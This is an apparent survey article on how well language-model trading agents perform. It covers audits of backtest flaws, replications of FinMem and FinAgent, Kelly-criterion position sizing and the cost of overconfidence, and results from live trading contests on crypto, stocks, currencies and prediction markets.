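In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, an audit published in November, Zhang (2026) checked 91 papers on language-model trading for these faults. Zhang pre-registered the audit, fixing the list of papers, the questions, the analysis and five predictions before looking at the answers. Language models answered the questions about each paper and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script checked against the paper. A second model then answered the questions for 18 of the papers without access to the first set of answers. Its answers matched the first set 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the question.

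Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test:

- 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% deducted a flat rate, and 9% estimated costs from market data.
- The median test lasted 12 months, and about a quarter of the tests lasted six months or less.
- In 51 papers, the test was not known to come after the model's training cutoff. All but one of these (98%) had no control for look-ahead through the model's memory.
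- Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for the model's memory and reported a number of trials.

The 98% is high partly because Zhang's group excludes papers known to have tested after the cutoff. Across all 75 papers, 54 (72%) had no such control. Those 54 results didn't necessarily all come from memory, and many of the papers gave too little information to tell whether the test overlapped the training data.

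Zhang's predictions about short tests and uncontrolled look-ahead were correct, but the other three were wrong. Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies they had tried, and fewer than 5% to correct for it. Instead, 40% reported a count or a corrected result, and 9% reported a corrected one. The 40% figure overstates how many papers accounted for the number of strategies tried, because 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count were counting repeated runs of the same strategy.

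Zhang also predicted that papers with longer tests, and papers that deducted costs, would report lower Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers in the audit gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and only two of those ignored costs. That was too little data to test either prediction, so shorter tests may still inflate published results.

The papers came from a collection Zhang had put together, not a systematic search, and Zhang sells research tools in this area. The published codes and quotations let others check the counts. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 well-known papers by hand and also found large gaps. None of the trading evaluations they examined had corrected for the number of trials.

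### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

To find out how much the faults matter, researchers have to rerun the agents under better conditions, because an audit of reporting can't show this. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so for two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, using their testing system, FINSABER.

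The researchers first retested FinMem on stocks and a period for which it had looked good. Its original paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla over six months from October 2022. The rerun, which included commissions, gave 0.93 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.40 with another. On Microsoft, the ratio fell from 1.44 to 0.79 with one version and −0.55 with the other. When changing the model version changes the result this much, an owner can't learn much about the agent from six months on one stock.

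Li, Kim and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024. They drew stocks from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later dropped out of the market, and selected them by several methods. Across 91 randomly selected stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year and buying and holding returned 9.9%, but FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. These figures are averages across many stocks and periods, so a few very large gains could have raised FinAgent's average return without raising its average Sharpe ratio much. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in the settings where the researchers measured it.

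FINSABER did not control for memory, and GPT-4o's training data probably covered much of the test period. That would normally help the agents, so their poor results are more convincing. The test is weaker evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o is an old model and both agent designs are early ones.

*The Alpha Illusion*, by Ye and colleagues, argues more broadly that published profits do not show that an agent is ready to trade real money. They say the profits could come from forecasting skill, but also from memory of the test period, from leaving out costs, or from luck in a short sample. The newsletter harbourfrontquant quotes and summarises the paper in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*

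Ye and colleagues also argue that three problems would remain even if backtests were perfect. A model's confidence can't be used as a probability for trading, a good story about a stock doesn't ensure that an order is executed well, and a model's preferences can become hidden bets. For example, a model trained on a lot of praise for large technology companies may keep buying their shares, and its owner may mistake a rise in technology shares for skill. They therefore recommend using language models to extract information from news and filings, separate quantitative models to make the forecasts, and other software to handle calibration, position size and execution.

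The argument about evidence is strong, but the case for taking forecasts away from language models is less certain. Recalibration can turn some models' stated confidence into usable probabilities, and Alur and colleagues improved on market prices by combining them with a language model's forecasts. A separate forecasting model would also need its own backtest. Even if it had no memory of the news, its designer could still choose it from a hundred candidates because it had the best backtest results.

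### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest way to keep a model's memory out of a test is to use only dates after its training cutoff. This works if the developer's stated cutoff is correct, but it leaves very little data. Six months of returns give a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1.4, and an owner who waits four years for a better estimate will probably have replaced the model. Wang scored 34 versions of the agents on 75 earnings announcements that came after every model's cutoff. One version had a t-statistic above 2, which is about as many as chance would produce in 34 attempts.

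Researchers can get a longer test by training a model only on text from before the test period, so that it can't have memorized what happened during that period. But training such a model is expensive and requires reliable dates, since a web page from 2014 may contain later edits. One recent example that Gao and colleagues cite has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. If it trades badly, that is little evidence that a larger model would too.

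Hiding names and dates lets an owner test the actual model on old data. Wang replaced each company with an alias, masked its products and executives, removed the dates and rescaled the prices. A scan of 4,830 of the resulting prompts found no ticker, company name or date. A model might still recognise the crash of 2020 from the price movements alone.

Masking company names can also remove knowledge that an agent could legitimately use. In a second test, Wang had agents decide whether to buy stocks that had fallen on bad news. For events after Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, the stocks it chose with names visible did 2.4 percentage points better over 20 trading days than those it chose with names hidden. The margin of error was wide, but the model couldn't have remembered these events. Knowing what kind of company was involved may have helped it choose.

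A simpler check is to ask the model for the outcome directly, as Gao and colleagues did with Kodak. If it answers correctly, the owner should distrust the backtest. An answer of "unknown" is less informative, because a familiar headline in another prompt may still trigger recall of the outcome.

Recording the number of trials does not correct for look-ahead, which is a separate fault. Gencay demonstrated this by deliberately including a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 in the first period and 52 in the second, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was a perfect 1.00. The record also covers only trials inside the system. If the owner tried ten other agents last year, or chose momentum strategies after reading that they had done well, those trials are missing from the count.

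The correction can also reject a strategy that works. Gencay repeated a smaller version of the search five times, and each time found a strategy that made money in the later four-year period, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None of the five passed the test. Holding equal amounts of the stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same period, and four years of data were not enough to tell whether the strategies had a real edge or had just risen with the market.

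## How a forecast becomes a position, and what overconfidence costs

An agent can have a real edge on every trade and still lose nearly all of its owner's money by betting too much. The right size for a position depends on the forecast, the price, and how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Prediction-market contracts are the simplest example, because the buyer can't lose more than the price.

### The Kelly fraction

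Suppose a contract costs *q* dollars and pays $1 with probability *p*, and the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its capital. If the event happens, the capital grows by a factor of 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If not, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − *f*. Over a series of bets these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the average growth rate per bet is:

growth = *p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

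Growth is highest where its derivative with respect to *f* is zero:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the Kelly fraction, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956:

*f* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

The numerator is the edge, and the denominator is the profit on a winning contract. If the edge is negative, the agent should not buy. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) notes that over the long run this stake also minimises the average time to reach a given level of wealth.

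If a contract costs 50 cents and the true probability is 55%, the Kelly fraction is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, so an agent with $10,000 stakes $1,000. Its capital grows by about 0.5% per bet. If it stakes 10% of its current capital on each of 100 such bets and wins 55, it ends with about $16,500.

### What an overconfident forecast costs

If the agent instead believes the probability is 70%, it is right that the contract is cheap, but it stakes 40% of its capital, and its account shrinks by about 4.4% per bet. The table shows the results for other levels of belief, with the true probability still 55%.

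| Believed probability | Stake | Growth per bet | $10,000 after 55 wins in 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.4% | $14,550 |
| 55% | 10% | +0.5% | $16,500 |
| 60% | 20% | about 0 | $9,860 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | $1,980 |
| 70% | 40% | −4.4% | $113 |

A win followed by a loss leaves the 10% bettor with 99% of the original capital, and the 40% bettor with only 84%. Wins are not frequent enough to make up for the 40% bettor's larger loss. Yet that bettor has an expected profit of 4% of capital on every bet. If thousands of agents each made 100 of these bets, their average account would hold about $505,000, because a few would be extraordinarily lucky, while the median account would hold $113. An owner who looks only at the average profit would choose the 40% stake, even though it loses most of the money in most accounts.

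The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that betting too much costs more than betting too little by the same amount. The difference is small near the best stake, but an agent that underbets misses at most 0.5% growth per bet, while one that overbets can lose everything.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of AI agents in sports betting, give a useful way to write the growth rate of an agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction:

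growth = (market's distance from the truth) − (agent's distance from the truth)

Distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the example, the market's distance is 0.005 and the agent's is 0.050. Subtracting the second from the first gives the growth rate of about −0.045. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, uses the same measure to study misjudged probabilities and miscalculated stakes.

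For prices near 50 cents, growth under full Kelly is roughly 2 × (market's error)² − 2 × (agent's error)². *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls the agent's error its perception error. If the market is 5 points too low and the agent is 5 points too high, growth is about zero. Full Kelly therefore suits only an agent whose probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, which is much harder than picking the right side of the bet.

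Stocks need a slightly different formula. If a position rises by a fraction *u* with probability *p* and otherwise falls by a fraction *d*, the Kelly fraction is *p*/*d* − (1 − *p*)/*u*. For ROAR, with a 60% chance of a 10% rise and a 40% chance of an 8% fall, that gives 0.60/0.08 − 0.40/0.10 = 3.5. The agent would hold $35,000 of stock in a $10,000 account and borrow the rest. Changing the forecast probability by one percentage point changes this position by $2,250. The formula assumes that ROAR cannot fall below $46. If the stock opened 30% lower after bad news, the position would lose $10,500, more than the whole account.

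### Betting a fraction of Kelly

Most people who use the Kelly formula stake only part of what it recommends, usually a half or a quarter. In the example, a quarter of the overconfident agent's 40% is 10%, which happens to be the right stake. An agent that put the probability at 60% would need to stake half of what the formula recommends, and one that put it at 55% would need no reduction.

A short derivation in Morse's research notes shows that fractional Kelly is the same as staking full Kelly on a blend of the forecast and the market price. If the agent gives its own 70% forecast a weight of one quarter and the 50-cent price a weight of three quarters, the blended probability is 55%. The full Kelly stake on 55% is 10%, the same as a quarter of the full Kelly stake on 70%. The blending that Alur and colleagues used to improve forecasts therefore also reduces the stake.

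Professional gamblers used fractional stakes long before language models existed. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) gives the examples of Bill Benter, who bet on horse races, and Ed Thorp, who applied Kelly's formula to blackjack and then to securities. Grady and colleagues add that Benter first combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's odds. In Metel's tests, a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities bet far less than standard Kelly and earned the highest returns.

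An agent has reason to bet less than full Kelly even when its probabilities are right. If it makes many small bets at full Kelly, the chance that its capital ever falls to half its starting amount is about 50%. At half Kelly, that chance drops to about 12.5%, and its capital grows three quarters as fast.

### How much of a claimed edge is real

Choosing the fraction by habit leaves a lot to luck. A better method is to estimate how much of a typical claimed edge is real. Suppose that true edges vary around zero with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the agent's forecast errors have a standard deviation of *τ*. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the best estimate of the true edge is:

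estimated edge = claimed edge × *s*² / (*s*² + *τ*²)

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If true edges typically vary by 2 points and errors by 6, the claimed edge should be multiplied by 4 / (4 + 36) = 0.1, so a claimed edge of 10 points implies a true edge of about 1. Quarter Kelly, which multiplies the bet by 0.25, would still be two and a half times too large for this agent. It would be right for an agent whose errors were about 1.7 times as large as the typical true edge.

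*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a theoretical paper on quantitative investing, shows that staking this fraction of Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as staking full Kelly on the shrunken one. An owner who shrinks the forecast and also bets a quarter of Kelly has therefore corrected for the same error twice. That may still be sensible for an owner who wants smaller drawdowns, but it should be a deliberate choice. According to the paper, a strategy with more adjustable settings, fitted to the same amount of data, has larger estimation errors and should be bet at a smaller fraction of Kelly. A researcher who has fitted a strategy as far as the data can support should bet half Kelly at most.

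*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) tested several ways of estimating the shrinkage factor, in simulations and on tennis betting data. The reduced stakes did better than raw Kelly in both.

An owner can estimate the factor from an agent's record by plotting, for each resolved contract, the outcome minus the price against the forecast minus the price. The slope of the best-fitting line is the estimate. Single outcomes are so noisy that, with errors like those above, the owner needs about 6,000 independent forecasts to get a standard error of 0.1. With 58 forecasts the standard error is about 1, so the owner can't tell whether the agent's edges are entirely real or nine-tenths error. Until there is enough data, the owner has to choose the fraction largely by judgement, and the growth table is a good reason to choose a low one.

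### Why the largest claimed edges are the likeliest errors

If true edges have a standard deviation of 2 points, a real edge of 10 points is a five-standard-deviation event and should occur about once in 3.5 million contracts, while an error of 10 points in the same direction should occur about once in 21. When the agent reports a 10-point edge, most of it is therefore far more likely to be error than real edge.

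Searching makes this worse. An agent that checks 100 contracts and buys the most attractive one should expect a claimed edge of about 16 points, of which only 1.6 are real. *Inference on Winners*, a statistics paper, calls this the winner's curse and gives the example of picking the investment strategy that performed best in historical data. A trading agent repeats this kind of selection every time it looks for a trade.

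Under the bell-curve assumption, larger claimed edges are worth much less than they appear, but still more than smaller ones. This may not hold for real agents, because some of their errors are blunders. An agent that misreads a contract's rules or uses an old price may claim an edge of 40 points where there is none, so a claim of 40 points can be worth less than a claim of 5.

Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent to trade on the prediction market Polymarket. On 20 March 2026, for example, it considered a contract on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. The market price implied a 34.6% chance of "no", while the agent estimated 82%, a claimed edge of 47 points. Full Kelly betting would have meant staking 72.5% of the account on "no". The agent proposed a quarter of that, or $1,812 for every $10,000 in the account.

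In the published trace, the agent's evidence included a note that oil had risen above "70+" but no current oil price, and the best prices in the order book did not match the market snapshot it was using. Traders who put the chance of $100 oil within eleven days at 65% had probably seen a price much closer to $100. With a gap that large, the agent should have checked its data before proposing any stake.

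### When costs make it better not to trade

A shrunken edge still has to cover the cost of the trade. The Kalshi fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract is more than the 1 point that remains of a claimed 10-point edge. To break even, this agent would need a claimed edge of 17.5 points:

minimum claimed edge = cost / shrinkage factor

If the agent's errors were only 2 points, the factor would be 0.5 and the minimum would fall to 3.5 points. Better forecasts let an agent trade more often and more profitably.

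The gap between buying and selling prices adds to the cost. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting no-bet zone. If "yes" costs 52 cents and "no" costs 51, an agent whose forecast lies between 49% and 52% should not bet. The paper applies this rule to the raw forecast, so an owner who uses the shrunken forecast will trade even less often.

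Fees add up quickly in a small account. When Gu and colleagues ran an agent on Kalshi for 26 days with $200, it paid $26.31 in fees, or 13% of its starting money, even with a rule against trading in a market again until the price had moved at least 10 cents since its last trade there. The account still made a profit, but 26 days is too short to tell how much of it was luck.

### Five ways to trade the same forecasts

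In the replay of 58 Polymarket trades mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues compared five policies on Raven-Agent's archived decisions. Every policy used the same forecasts and prices, so returns differed only because of which trades each policy accepted and how much it staked.

| Policy | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
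| Same trades, stakes proportional to claimed edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on edges above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The filters rejected trades with old market data, low model confidence, too little liquidity, or too much money already committed to the same event. They seem more useful than requiring a minimum edge, which barely improved the return. That makes sense if the worst forecasts claim the largest edges, because those trades would still pass the minimum.

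The jump from −4.7% to +15.9% is harder to explain. Quarter-Kelly stakes also grow with the claimed edge, and staking by claimed edge was disastrous on the unfiltered trades. Wang and colleagues credit the filters with removing the forecasts that caused the losses. Caps on the stakes may also have helped, and so may Kelly's formula, which puts more money on expensive contracts than a purely proportional rule does. The replay can't separate these causes because no policy applied quarter-Kelly stakes to all 58 trades or proportional stakes to the filtered 42.

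The sample is also very small. The intervals in the paper's appendix come from resampling the trades, and only the full Raven-Agent policy's interval is entirely above zero. The intervals for all three fixed-stake policies include zero, so the replay doesn't establish that the filters alone helped. Resampling also treats the trades as independent, although several contracts could depend on the same news, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Adding 90 trades from an earlier version gave a return of 5.9% with fixed stakes, but the interval ran from −4.5% to +16.1%. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the quarter-Kelly test on this larger set, because the earlier version had traded with about 100 times as much capital. I would rely most on the finding that staking in proportion to unfiltered edges led to a large loss.

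### When large claimed edges do pay

Gu and colleagues found the opposite for better forecasters. They simulated trades on 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt, using recorded buying and selling prices and assuming the trades did not move the market. Claude Fable 5 returned 29.0% with stakes proportional to the claimed edge and about 2% with equal stakes on every market. GPT-5.6 Sol returned 26.7% and about 4%, respectively. Six of the 18 combinations made a statistically significant profit with proportional stakes. For most of the weaker combinations, the staking method made little difference.

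The disagreement with the Raven-Agent replay probably comes from the accuracy of the forecasts. Fable 5 and Sol were both more accurate than the market price, while Raven-Agent's forecasts did worse than always forecasting 50%. Gu and colleagues also found that a group of models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 picked the right side less often as their claimed edge grew, from over 50% of the time at small edges to under 30% at edges of 50 points. For Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed roughly flat. A falling rate is not always a bad sign, since low-priced contracts rarely win even when they are worth buying. But the first group lost an average of 8.6%, despite an average calibration error of only 0.024, while the second gained 15.8%.

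The better models' forecasts were also closer to the market price. About 94% of Gemini 3's were within 15 points of it. If an agent rarely forecasts a large edge, its owner has more reason to believe the forecast when it does.

In the same simulation, full Kelly lost essentially the whole account for 17 of the 18 combinations, even for better models such as Fable 5. The exception was Sol, whose account grew more than twelvefold, with an enormous margin of error. Some of the losses may come from how the test applied Kelly. The formula printed in the paper divides by 1 − *q* even for bets on "no", when it should divide by *q*. If *q* is 0.90 and the forecast is 50%, the printed formula stakes four times the account, while the correct one stakes 44%. The losses are therefore weaker evidence against full Kelly than they appear, but the growth table still gives enough reason to avoid it.

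### When training for accuracy lowers returns

Training an agent to be right more often may not avoid these problems. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to predict from daily Bitcoin prices, trading volumes and technical indicators whether the price would rise, stay flat or fall the next day. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training made the model considerably more accurate but lowered its return in simulated trading. According to Wang and colleagues, the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

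*The Losing Winner* blames the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. An agent that gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time and still loses money. Training that rewards only the number of correct days doesn't teach the model to avoid the tenth. A label such as "rising" also contains no probability, so it can't be used to calculate a Kelly stake. The result shows that an owner can't take a higher accuracy score as evidence of a better trading agent, but it comes from one small model trading one asset and doesn't show that accuracy generally hurts returns.

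### Models that set their own stakes

Agents don't reliably use Kelly's formula, even though it takes only one line of code. In KellyBench, five models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, building their own forecasting models and choosing their own bets. Nearly every model discussed Kelly stakes in its reasoning, but in 7 of the 25 runs the agent wrote code for the Kelly stake and never called it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct fractional-Kelly function, didn't use it, and ended one run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

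Better sizing alone would not have made these agents profitable. All five models lost money on average, and on the bets they placed, their probabilities were less accurate than the bookmaker's. The growth formula predicts a loss in that case even before the bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. Some of the edges they found were plainly errors. Luton Town had just been promoted and had no Premier League matches in the data. One agent recognised that its apparent edge on Luton came from this gap and stopped betting on the team, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 judged an edge on a Burnley match implausible but followed its model anyway.

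*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) let four models stake up to $100 of virtual money on each match. The models agreed on the likeliest result in 92% of matches, yet their returns ranged from −18% to +10%. Claude Opus 4.8, which did worst, placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite result and tended to stake more when its confidence was low, because it rated those bets as good value. Kelly's formula can justify a large stake on an unlikely result, but only if the price is low enough to give a real edge, and Claude lost 24% on its bets against the market. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets, while Grok made a profit but placed only five. Favourites won more often than their odds implied in this tournament, which made betting against them look worse than it might in another year.

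Language models can get even simple arithmetic wrong. In three of the nine betting runs in Todasco's experiment with fictional currency, the bets slightly exceeded the money available. Ordinary code can calculate a stake and check it against the balance without such mistakes, so an owner gains little by leaving this step to the model.

The model's judgement is more useful for deciding whether an edge exists. In one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 compared its results with the market's, concluded that it had no edge, and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season.

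## How agents have performed when they chose the trades

Live tests avoid two of the main faults of backtests, where a model may have memorised the outcomes and researchers can try repeatedly on the same data. However, live tests tend to be short, and each agent usually gets only one attempt. Several groups have run them since October 2025, mostly with real money, and most of the accounts have lost value.

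| Test | Agents | Starting money | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, crypto | 6 models | $10,000 each, real | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | −63% to +22% |
| Alpha Arena, stocks | 8 models with 4 accounts each | $10,000 per account, real | about two weeks from 20 November 2025 | 6 of 32 accounts made a profit |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 6 models | $10,000 each, real | 57 days from 12 January 2026 | −31% to −16% |
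| Agentic Trader, currencies | 10 models | $100,000 each, not stated whether real | six weeks from April 2026 | −15% to +10% |

### Live trading with the agent in charge

Nof1, a US research lab, runs Alpha Arena to study how models behave in real markets. Its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a language model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance". In the first round, six models traded perpetual contracts, which follow the price of a cryptocurrency and allow high leverage. All six got the same instructions and market data, but no news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the leverage limit as 20 times. At that limit, a 5% move against a position wipes out the money behind it.

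Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together, the six accounts lost $16,829 of their $60,000, or 28%.

The ranking might have been very different a week earlier. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October. By the end of the contest, Qwen had fallen about 39% from that peak and DeepSeek about 48%. Nof1 itself warned that the results "may be the result of luck", according to Asianet Newsable.

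Trading fees hurt some of the agents badly. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, or 13% of its starting money. Qwen paid more, $1,654, on only 43 trades, because it took much larger positions. Counting trades would therefore have made Qwen look more cautious than it was. All six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades, so Qwen didn't win by being right much more often than the others.

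In the stock rounds, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper, lists them as Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max. Each model had a baseline account, one with strict stop-losses, one in which it could see how its rivals were doing, and one with a looser leverage limit. The models lost about a third of their combined capital, according to Awesome Capital's *Wall Street Keeps Testing AI Traders, But Most Are Still Underperforming* (2026), which reposts a summary of a Bloomberg report.

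Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across all four accounts. The other three accounts therefore gained less than 5% on average. In one round Grok made 158 trades while Qwen, with the same instructions, made 1,418. Qwen had made only 43 in the crypto round, so how a model trades in one market may not carry over to another. Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could change how often a model traded, how much it staked and which direction it favoured, so an owner who copies the winning model but writes a new prompt may find that it trades rather differently.

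The 32 results are weaker evidence than 32 separate tests would be, because every account traded the same few assets over the same two weeks. The tokens also differed from ordinary shares in liquidity and settlement rules. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to add buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies for comparison in later experiments, but the next season had not started by late November 2026.

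Prediction markets test forecasts more directly. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six models trade a fixed list of Kalshi markets, making a new decision every 15 to 45 minutes. Software outside the models capped the position in each market at 15% of the account. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they saw summaries of their past wins and losses.

| Model | Return | Trades | Winning share of positions held to settlement |
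|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

Trading costs probably explain much of these losses. Suppose an agent buys a contract at 50 cents and sells it at 48 cents while the quoted prices stay the same. It loses 2 cents to the spread and about 3.5 cents to Kalshi's fees, or 11% of its stake. The agents sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they often paid to exit as well as to enter.

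Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of the positions each agent held to settlement. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the agents bet on temperatures and snowfall than of how well they forecast in general. These markets are hard to beat with a web search because other traders can read the same forecasts.

Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of correct calls. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related positions settled against it together. The 15% cap applied to each market separately, so it didn't stop the agent from effectively making one large bet across several markets.

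From 9 February the same six models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market, and lost only 1.1% on average. They may simply have risked less, since Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades there and Grok 4.20 made 18. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. That figure looks too high, because the average Kalshi account was already down 13.8% by 14 February and finished down 24%.

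Zhang and colleagues also tried four newer models with simulated money, and one gained 6% on Polymarket. But that test lasted three days and filled every order, whereas the live agents often found nobody willing to trade at their price.

The agents in Hong Kong did better. Jiang, Li and colleagues let ten models trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (July 2026). Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite also made money. GPT-5.4 and a GLM model roughly broke even, a MiniMax model and Claude Opus 4.6 had larger losses, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* names Qwen as the winner but in one place credits Kimi with the highest return.

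DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800. Trading less didn't guarantee a profit, however, since Claude lost 31% on 38 trades in the crypto round. Currency pairs have no general tendency to rise, so agents couldn't rely on making a profit just by holding them. But an agent could still have gained by holding the S&P index or gold while it rose, and the school doesn't compare the results with any benchmark.

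DeepSeek came second in the crypto round and last in Hong Kong. Qwen won both, but with different versions. If all ten entrants in Hong Kong had been equally good, Qwen would still have had a one-in-ten chance of winning again. The research blog Flat Circle compared 11 public contests of this kind. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, according to Awesome Capital.

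Results seem no better with larger numbers of agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no ability to predict price direction in either of two fleets, one of which lost money.

### Whether the profits came from skill

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* uses simulated trading so that it can run the same agents many times over the same period. A live contest can't be rerun to check whether the winner was lucky. Six models traded 56 large US stocks, starting with $100,000, over three periods: January to November 2026, when the market rose; 2022, when it fell; and 2020, when it crashed and recovered. The agents made decisions after every fifth trading day, and their orders filled at the next morning's price, with costs deducted. They could hold up to ten stocks and could not borrow or sell short. In some runs they saw the companies' real names, and in others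 they saw aliases.

The benchmark then estimates each agent's alpha from this equation:

return above cash = alpha + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + noise

The market term is the S&P 500's return above cash. The other terms are the extra returns of small companies over large ones, the Nasdaq 100 over the S&P 500, and recent winners over recent losers. *b*₁ is the portfolio's market beta. If an agent has a beta of 0.5 and the market beats cash by 8 percentage points, 4 points of the agent's return come from being in the market.

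These are the average returns from the runs with aliases:

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
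| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Every model beat the S&P 500 in 2022 because the agents kept more than half of their money in cash and so lost less when the market fell. This would have looked like skill to anyone who saw only that year. In 2026 they held 57% in stocks on average and missed part of the market's rise.

Across all 91 runs, with and without real names, no alpha was statistically significant. In the median run, exposure to the market and the three styles accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts. The standard error of alpha in a single run was about 7 percentage points a year, so even an agent that beat its exposures by 10 points a year would usually not have had a significant alpha. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these models probably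 didn't have a useful edge on average.

When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the random seed, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The seed determines the aliases that replace the company names. In 2026 the gap between the best and worst models' average returns was only 8.7 points. Rerunning a model with the same seed, sometimes after small changes to the benchmark's code, changed its return by about as much as a new seed did. If the live contests were as noisy, small differences between neighbouring models on their leaderboards mean very little.

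The benchmark also checks the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, which give much more data than the final returns. It compares each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these agents averaged the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

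Their timing of the 2020 crash was worse. At the market's peak in February they had 69% of their money in stocks on average. By the low on 23 March they had cut this to 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%.

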